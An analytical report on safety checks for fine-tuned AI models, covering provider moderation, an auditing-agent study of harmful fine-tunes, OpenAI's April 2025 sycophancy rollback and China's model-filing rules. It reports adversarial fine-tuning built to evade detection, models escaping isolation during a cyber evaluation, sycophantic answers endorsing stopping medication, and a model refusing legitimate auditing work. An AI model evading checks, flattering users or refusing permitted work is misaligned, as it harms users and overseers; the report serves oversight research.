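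Developers have also complained about the screening of training data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another developer reported that OpenAI rejected a file for GPT-4.1 mini, although the same file had been used to train GPT-3.5. The developer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation model, at a very sensitive setting, and found nothing. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* describes a job that finished training in 47 minutes but then hit an internal error on every attempt at the safety evaluation. The developer could not use the model, although nobody had found it unsafe. A legal requirement would need a rule for this case, such as a deadline by which the tester must give a verdict or repeat the test at its own expense.

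The only remedy in Microsoft's instructions is to change something and resubmit. They do not describe an appeal for a customer who thinks the test was wrong. Free resubmission helps honest customers, but it also lets malicious ones keep trying. To limit this, a provider could count each customer's failures and send repeated ones to a human reviewer.

### How much an automated audit catches

Neither company's guide gives the detection rate of its check. The nearest thing to an outside estimate comes from Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an AI agent what a provider would have (the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model) and asked it to investigate and score the risk from 0 to 10. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4; the more powerful Opus 4 had stricter safeguards and refused some of the work.

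The researchers tested eight deliberately harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, all made from GPT models through OpenAI's service. The agent audited each model 20 times with every combination of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per combination. The researchers could adjust the cut-off score to miss fewer harmful models, but this would raise more false alarms, or do the reverse. The table gives the share of harmful-model audits that ended in detection for seven of the set-ups.

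| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools except running code | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
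| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a lead auditor, with data and questions only | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The standard benchmark consists of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, much like the fixed test that a simple rule might require. At a 1% false alarm rate, it identified 19.4% of the harmful models, while the auditing agent with every tool identified 56.2%. Many of the harmful models answered standard questions much as a safe model would. The agent did better when it could read the training data first and work out what to ask. A regulator with access only to the finished model through an ordinary interface would lack this advantage.

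The 56.2% detection rate comes with a false alarm rate of 1%, which here means one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. If the cut-off is set high enough to avoid that false alarm, the agent with all its tools detects only 6.2%. Without the ability to run code, it detects 4.2% at the 1% false alarm rate, but its detection rate hardly changes at the 5% level. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to over 5%, and the uncertainty is greater here because the audits covered only five benign models.

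The combined audit looks more dependable. Ten agents investigated separately, and a lead auditor read their conclusions and could also check their full transcripts and investigate further. The combined audit detected 49.4% without any false alarms, although it could only read the data and question the models. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. Repeated measurement helps here, as it does with ordinary safety scores, because one agent can fixate on a misleading example.

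Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. Training on Alpaca, the ordinary instruction data that Fraser and colleagues used, can also weaken safeguards. Egler and colleagues classed these models as benign because nobody had meant to make them harmful. That suits a search for attackers, but it means the study gives no detection rate for accidental loss of safety, which may be the more common problem. A gate that is also meant to catch accidental damage, like Microsoft's, might correctly stop some of these models.

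The harmful models were also hard to detect, because the researchers chose cases whose training examples looked harmless individually and which had already got past the defences on OpenAI's service. Cruder attempts would presumably be easier to catch. However, an attacker who knew about the auditor could design training data to mislead it. The researchers tried to distract the auditor this way and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Detection also depends heavily on which model does the auditing. When the auditor had only the data and questions to work with, replacing Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's o3 lowered detection at a 1% false alarm rate from 20.3% to 16.6%. Both are 2025 models, and a more capable auditor could do considerably better.

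### Why most blocked jobs could be harmless

If customers submitted 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 were harmful, the agent with all its tools would catch about 56 of the harmful ones. It would also block 1% of the 9,900 acceptable jobs, or 99, so only about 36% of the 155 jobs it blocked would be harmful. The figure of 100 is invented, but harmful jobs are surely a small minority.

In the notation of the net-benefit formula, where p is the share of unsafe models, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

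**Share of blocked jobs that are harmful = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)**

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Test | Harmful jobs in 10,000 | False alarm rate | Harmful jobs caught | Acceptable jobs blocked | Harmful share of blocked jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with all tools | 100 | 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| Benchmark only | 100 | 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| Agent with all tools | 10 | 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |
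| Agent with all tools, if its true false alarm rate is 5% | 100 | 5% | 56 | 495 | 10% |

In every row of the table, therefore, most customers whose jobs fail have done nothing wrong. This is a strong argument for allowing appeals but a weaker one against the test, because human reviewers could check 155 blocked jobs but not 10,000. They would need to see the auditor's evidence, which a stored verdict of "not deployable" doesn't include. Reviewing the blocked jobs also wouldn't catch the 44 harmful ones that passed.

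Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on what they cost. The invented values used earlier were $1,000,000 for the harm avoided and $50,000 for wrongly blocking a model. With those values, and assuming that every failure stops a release, the agent is worth running if it costs less than about $5,100 per job. For the benchmark alone, the limit is about $1,400. An automated audit of about twenty steps probably costs far less than either amount. If half of the blocked customers train a similar model somewhere else, the agent's limit falls to about $2,300.

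To repeat this calculation with real figures, an outsider would need to know how many jobs the companies block and how many of those blocks are mistakes. The guides from Microsoft and OpenAI include neither number, nor any before-and-after comparison showing whether the checks have made customers' models safer. The closest evidence is Fraser and colleagues' small trial on GPT-4o-mini, which cannot separate the effect of the release check from that of OpenAI's other protections.

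### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform

OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes how the company is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The closure notice was still in OpenAI's guide in August.

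The schedule gives no reason. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting them is now "cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention safety or the cost of running the checks.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI plans to remove fine-tuned versions of several older models on 23 October 2026, including those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues used in their experiment. A provider that hosts derivative models can remove all of them at once, regardless of their original test results.

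Other companies have kept their fine-tuning services open. Microsoft expanded its service in April by letting customers in 13 regions train o4-mini at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). Sawers reported in May that customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services.

A check triggered by fine-tuning will not apply to customers who leave OpenAI's platform and write better prompts instead, because they will no longer change any weights. Others will train open-weight models on their own machines. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who thinks a small group of companies is now training more than ever, with its own specialists and chips, while everyone else has stopped. If Voss is right, the remaining fine-tuning is moving to companies that can release a model without asking a provider to test it.

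## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed internal review

OpenAI also fine-tunes its own models and reviews them before release. In April 2025, a further-trained version of GPT-4o passed that review, and OpenAI released it to ChatGPT users. The company withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them against their own interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained the update, what it tested and why it released it.

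### How OpenAI made and tested the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them in a single model and evaluates the result. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

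For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If users' votes make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.74. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.75, and training starts to favour flattery.

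The combined model went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time using it | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
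| A/B test | How a small group of users responded to the new version | Users liked it |

OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' impressions were enough to hold back a model with good scores. It released the model and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

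Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports that, in the meantime, ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. These reports do not show how common such answers were. The brief also describes graver cases, including a death, in its discussion of sycophancy generally, but it does not attribute them to this update. ChatGPT had problems with sycophancy both before and after the update.

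### What went wrong in the review

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, included one against it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. Georgetown Law points to two public collections of sycophancy tests that OpenAI could have used. Those tests might not have caught this model's sycophancy, since much of the research had looked at whether models repeat a user's opinions or mistakes, which is a different problem from encouraging a person in a crisis.

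The existing safety tests were unlikely to find the model's sycophancy by accident, because they dealt mostly with people who want a model's help to do harm. A sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants reassurance. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

The A/B test could not make up for this, because it counted the same kind of votes that had rewarded the model during training. A good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked and was weak evidence that the answers were good for the people who liked them. In a blog post that reuses OpenAI's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts.

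Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, says that users preferred the version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder, which summarises the same reporting, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, and management approved it anyway for the sake of engagement. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Perhaps nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, in which case both accounts may be true. But if the New York Times reporting is right, staff had already told managers what a sycophancy test would have shown.

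Either way, no rule required OpenAI to act on the experts' doubts. In the net-benefit formula, s is the chance that a failed check stops a release. For a spot check at OpenAI, s depended entirely on whether the testers persuaded managers.

OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle. It did not announce the update in advance, and it later admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes. At the time, it published descriptions of its safety testing only for big launches, and it used red teaming (attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour) only for its most advanced models and risky new products. A routine update to GPT-4o probably had neither red teaming nor a published description of its testing. A law that required checks only for large changes might well have exempted this update too, although in the invented example above, shifting the reward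 by ten percentage points was enough to reverse what the training favoured.

### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring after release worked much better than the review. OpenAI recognised the fault within about two days of completing the rollout, reduced its effects the same night, and had replaced the model by Tuesday. It could make these changes because it hosts ChatGPT. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model like this.

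The rollback restored the March version, which The Decoder reports also had problems with sycophancy. A test that compares each update only with the previous one can miss this kind of gradual decline. If the test allowed a 10% rise in sycophantic answers per update, five consecutive updates could pass and together make such answers 61% more common (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

The weights may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A safety check required only after fine-tuning would not cover a later edit to that message, such as the one OpenAI made that Sunday night.

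### What OpenAI promised

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI undertook to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give expert spot checks more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure better how far models follow the Model Spec
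- in some cases, let volunteers try a new version first
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches matters most, because it is the only one that determines what happens after a bad result, but it is hard to verify. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for an independent check of them. In August, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy in the system card for GPT-5. That suggests the company was measuring the problem by then, but it does not show that a bad score could stop a release.

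Better evidence comes from a model that OpenAI trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model, during limited use by staff, failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and only then restored limited access. Behaviour problems did stop this model for a while, although OpenAI loses much less by interrupting a staff trial than by delaying a ChatGPT launch.

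OpenAI has also developed a test that might have caught the April update. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. Evaluators take recent conversations with users, delete the old model's last answer, and have the candidate model write a new one. They then count how often the new answers show an unwanted behaviour. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 such behaviours before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Across several releases, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were wrong by much more. At a factor of 1.5, a behaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 cases might have been predicted to occur in 15 or about 7.

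The method also makes tests harder for a model to tell apart from real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

Sycophancy in April 2025 was common enough for users to notice within days, so this method would probably have shown it if someone had been counting sycophantic answers. The method is much less useful for rare failures, because OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had sent only one message a week, a failure at that rate would have occurred 2,500 times a week.

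Outside testers can make similar but less accurate estimates. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. A regulator with access to the candidate model could therefore get a useful estimate without seeing private chats.

However, a poor result does not necessarily block a release. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI still released GPT-5.5, though the rates may have been low enough to accept.

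### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI reorganised its reviews in 2026 for a different reason. In July, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides its handling of its most advanced models into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese, explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving to another stage, and that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release.

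During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without internet access, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Before staff start using the model for real work, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Once staff are using it, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and reviews the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, and some now assess OpenAI's internal safety work, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access is narrowly limited.

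Having staff use a model first gives OpenAI time to look for faults before the public relies on it. The A/B test of April 2025 also began with a small group, but OpenAI used it to find out whether people liked the model. It is less clear whether the new reviews would apply to a similar update today, because they cover the most advanced models and deal mainly with escapes, cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI could still treat a new personality for an existing model as a minor change.

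OpenAI also wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework for them.

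A safety case might have exposed the lack of sycophancy testing in April 2025. Reviewers at the time looked for test results that gave a reason to stop the release, and a model can pass such a review because nobody has tested for the fault. In a safety case, anyone arguing that the update complied with the Model Spec would have needed evidence about sycophancy, and there was none. A safety case only works if someone is prepared to reject a weak argument.

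Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group, and to assess risks before staff widely use a model rather than afterward. The November reviews address the second request. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the framework was under revision.

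### Whether more process was the wrong lesson

One can reasonably argue that OpenAI should have left its reviews unchanged. Four kinds of check failed to stop the update, while ordinary monitoring exposed the fault in a few days. New tests tend to cover the last failure, and every future update has to wait for them. A quick rollback also lowers H, the harm that a gate can avoid, because a bad release lasts for days instead of months. However, Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

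The argument is weaker for a product with 500 million weekly users. A rollback on Monday did not help someone who had stopped taking medication on Saturday because of an approving answer from ChatGPT. This fault was also blatant enough that people ridiculed it publicly. Georgetown Law cites experts who expect subtler sycophancy to be harder to detect. Users who enjoy an answer also have little reason to report it.

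OpenAI probably needed a different decision rule more than it needed extra tests. Some of its experts had doubts before the launch, and it could have waited a few days to investigate. The delay would have done little harm, since the update was meant to improve the chatbot's personality. A rule that requires investigating testers' doubts before launch would also produce false alarms, because testers sometimes dislike harmless changes in tone. Outsiders have no figures on how often testers' hunches are right.

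## China's filing requirement for modified models

Microsoft and OpenAI judge the results of their own checks. In China, a government regulator reviews AI services before companies offer them to the public. A company that fine-tunes a model for such a service generally has to put the modified model through a full review, even if the base model has already passed one.

The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办), China's internet regulator (解 and 赵, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that Article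 17 generally applies to any generative AI product open to the public. The Measures do not cover research or internal use, according to the law firm Han Kun's newsletter, *汉坤专递* (2026).

### Which models need a full filing

A provider that runs its own model has to file it. An application that directly calls a model somebody else has filed needs only registration, a lighter process because the regulator has already reviewed the model. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

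The CAC's notice limits registration to direct use of a filed model and does not mention fine-tuning. Two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, 朱 and 吕 (2026), conclude in *企业AI备案了吗？* that a company should look to filing instead if it has trained, fine-tuned or restructured a filed model so substantially that it now controls a separate one, even if it calls that model through an ordinary API. The public rules do not define how much fine-tuning is substantial, whereas the European Union's guidance uses a training-compute threshold. 朱 and 吕 suggest considering whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed materially, who controls the model and who is responsible for its output.

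The consultancy AppInChina sets a lower threshold for a full filing. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) advises that an application is most likely to qualify for registration if its provider has not fine-tuned the model at all. Even training a small LoRA add-on suggests that a full filing is needed.

| What the company does | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Calls a filed model unchanged, with its own prompts and interface | Registration |
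| Gives an unchanged filed model its own documents to search | Usually registration, though Sabio advises asking the local office |
| Fine-tunes a filed model | Filing if the change is substantial, and probably in most other cases |
| Runs an unfiled open-weight model for the public | Filing |
| Uses a model only among its own staff | Generally neither |

A company with a lightly fine-tuned customer-service bot therefore cannot tell from the public rules which route applies, and it has an obvious reason to describe the model as unchanged. Sabio lists doing so among the common mistakes that delay registration.

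### How officials review a model

An undated guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the filing steps. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC, assesses its own model and submits the results, along with its blocked keywords, its test questions, and test accounts with and without content filters. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If satisfied, it sends the case to the national office for another review.

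A company that fails at the provincial stage revises its documents or adjusts the model, then resubmits. If it fails at the national stage, it has to start the filing again. One of the lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise thought a company could not really fail for good, because it can keep changing its model and trying again. Some companies fine-tune their models several times before the regulator is satisfied. In effect, this makes safety repair compulsory for any model that officials reject, although the company chooses the method.

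Scholars disagree about whether to call the filing requirement a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now merely register their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan, since officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline. At least on paper, a failed test in China is much more likely to stop a release than the doubts of OpenAI's testers were in April 2025.

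Registration practice varies between provinces, and according to Sabio, China has no uniform national checklist. The CAC's notice leaves registrations to local offices, but under the Guangzhou guide, they also go to the national office. Guangzhou does not ask applicants for a safety assessment report, while Sabio's typical package includes safety questions and test results. In 2024, Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded the documents.

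These differences affect many companies because a few places handle a large share of filings and registrations. 第一财经 reported that Guangdong province had 266 completed filings by 24 November 2026 (*广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026) and that Beijing had 352 registrations by 19 November (*北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

Many providers must also file their algorithms separately, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Since 9 November 2026, companies have been able to make both filings on one website, which the CAC announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

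### The test

The standard GB/T 45654-2025 has been in force since 1 November 2025. Government bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek drafted it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. However, its stated purpose is to support filing, registration and testing, so a provider that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

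The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Its Appendix B suggests a minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
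| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, answers that do not help the user | 20 |

The company writes the questions itself. It needs at least 2,000, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and should update them at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so the company also decides what most of the other 870 are about.

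At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks before any filter is applied, so a company cannot use a good filter to get a badly damaged model through the test. Under Appendix B, people check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. Both results must reach 90%. Human review is a sensible precaution because automatic judges often misread the answers of fine-tuned models.

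A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should refuse only have to cover the first two groups of risks in the table. People then test the model on at least 300 of each kind. It should refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The 5% limit would catch a crude safety patch like SafetyLock, which made models refuse many more harmless requests.

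### What a score of 90% means

Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. It passes with 100 unacceptable ones. If the questions are a random sample of those the model might face, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

With a score of 90%, the true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 88.1% to 91.9%. A model whose true rate is 89% has about a one in six chance of passing such a test. Requiring both the human and the automatic check to reach 90% reduces that chance to about 3% if the two samples are independent, but unlimited resubmission raises it again.

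The margin accounts only for random sampling error. It does not allow for a company that writes easy questions or trains its model on them. The standard gives, as one example of good practice, using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retesting it. The officials' own testing is the main protection against training to the test, but according to Bit Wise they publish nothing about what they test.

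A model can also fail completely on one kind of risk and still have a high average score. If 50 of the 2,000 questions cover a given type of risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could give unacceptable answers to every question on three such types and still score about 92.5%. OpenAI's check on customers' models avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each category.

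The standard also does not compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. If fine-tuning reduces acceptable answers from 99% to 91%, the model still passes, even though unacceptable answers have become nine times as common.

### Politics in the safety score

The risk list includes political censorship, so the test measures more than safety. Harming the national image and undermining national unity count as risks, just like promoting terrorism or revealing private information. An accurate answer about a forbidden political subject could lower a model's score. All unacceptable answers count equally, so no one can tell from a score of 92% whether the other 8% of answers praised terrorists or criticised the government.

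A general model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether, because the questions it should answer include at least 20 each on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must also be acceptable. For specialised models, which are often the product of fine-tuning, the company can drop subjects unrelated to the model's field from the permitted questions, but must then include them among those the model should refuse. A medical chatbot, for example, could pass by declining to talk about history.

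Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the officials' main concern would be controlling content. The campaign group Human Rights in China observes in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* that political requirements are increasingly part of how developers design and run AI systems.

The list has no specific entry for some of the dangers that worry safety researchers most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model that deceives its users. Broad entries, such as endangering national security or another person's health, might cover some of these dangers, but a company could meet every minimum in Appendix B without asking a question about any of them.

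This makes China's scores hard to interpret as evidence about release gates, because a rise in the pass rate might mean that models had become less harmful, more obedient, or both.

### When an updated model needs another test

The standard's main text sets requirements, while Appendix B, which is "for reference", describes how an assessor might check them. Many of the most precise numbers appear only in the appendix.

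| Subject | Main text | Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | At least 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software |
| Refusals | Refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others | At least 95% and at most 5%, with 300 questions of each kind |
| Important updates | Have a procedure for repeating the in-house safety assessment afterwards | Look for a record of an assessment after each important update |
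| Other updates | Have a safety strategy for updates; retesting is one example of a suitable measure | Look for the strategy |

A new in-house assessment is therefore due after every "important" update, but the standard does not define the word. A company could reasonably decide that fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts was unimportant, and it would then have no test results that could show otherwise. The update clause also sets no deadline for the assessment, so a company could apparently release an update and test it later, although the model must keep meeting the 90% requirement. For a filed model, the check on later fine-tuning is much weaker than the review before the first launch.

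Article 17 also requires providers to report changes to a filing. In September and October 2026, 国家网信办 recorded one changed filing and 133 new ones. Companies surely updated more than one filed model in those two months. Some may have filed a new version as a new service, but most updates probably did not lead to any published change. A headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) describes one extension, Apple's completed filing to offer its AI service on tablets and laptops. This changed where people could use the service, which is easier to see from outside than a change in its weights.

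Rules for AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, have clearer triggers. According to Han Kun, a provider must send the provincial office a new safety assessment when new technology changes the service significantly, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. "Significantly" is as vague as "important", but user numbers are easy to check. The user thresholds also cover the services where a fault would affect the most people, even if the model hasn't changed.

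Developers whose applications call another company's model depend on that company's updates. Sabio advises them to confirm that the filing covers the exact version they are buying, since one brand name can refer to several models. The notice that an application must show its users gives the model's name and its filing or registration number, but does not have to give the version.

### Enforcement and its effects

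The authorities act against unfiled services. According to 解 and 赵, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT in July 2023, shortly before the Measures took effect, for lacking permits under an earlier set of rules. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI and made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 report that officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in that phase. The figure covers every kind of violation, so the number that had skipped a filing is unknown. 朱 and 吕 also describe a company that added a filed model to its product and assumed that nothing more was necessary. Local inspectors made it correct the omission.

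Registrations have risen quickly since the campaign began, while filings have barely accelerated. The figures for July and August follow from the published totals.

| Months of 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

The campaign may have persuaded owners of existing applications to register. More companies may also be choosing to use a filed model without modifying it, since fine-tuning could require a full filing. That would reduce the number of untested models, but also discourage fine-tuning that makes a model safer or more useful. Ordinary market growth is a third possible explanation, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish among them.

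Filing was slow at first and has become faster in at least one city. Only 64 services had completed it by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in *China Daily*. In August 2024, the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and lower its cost to companies. By February 2026, Beijing had begun giving applicants individual guidance and cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Sabio tells companies to allow several weeks to several months even for the lighter registration route. A two-month review of each version would be unworkable for a company that fine-tunes its model every few weeks, which may be why the standard leaves retesting to the company.

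The burden is probably heavier for small firms in proportion to their size, although there seem to be no published figures on their spending. Appendix B suggests 3,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. People have to read at least 1,600 answers for each full round of testing. At one minute per answer, that takes about 27 hours, which is a more serious expense for a company with three employees than for Alibaba. A large company can also reuse its questions for many models.

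Records of training data could be a bigger obstacle for downstream developers. The standard calls for providers to document where their data came from and recommends that people check at least 4,000 items of each type of content, such as text or images. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can do both for the new data but may have no records of the original training data. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that the requirements for public-facing services might lead some companies to sell only to businesses, or to launch abroad while waiting for approval.

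CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. Enforcement seems most doubtful for updates. Officials can withhold a filing number from a new service until they are satisfied, but after launch they would have to learn that a company had changed its model and then decide that the change was important. However, Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between officials and providers, and a company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next product has a reason to take its in-house tests seriously.

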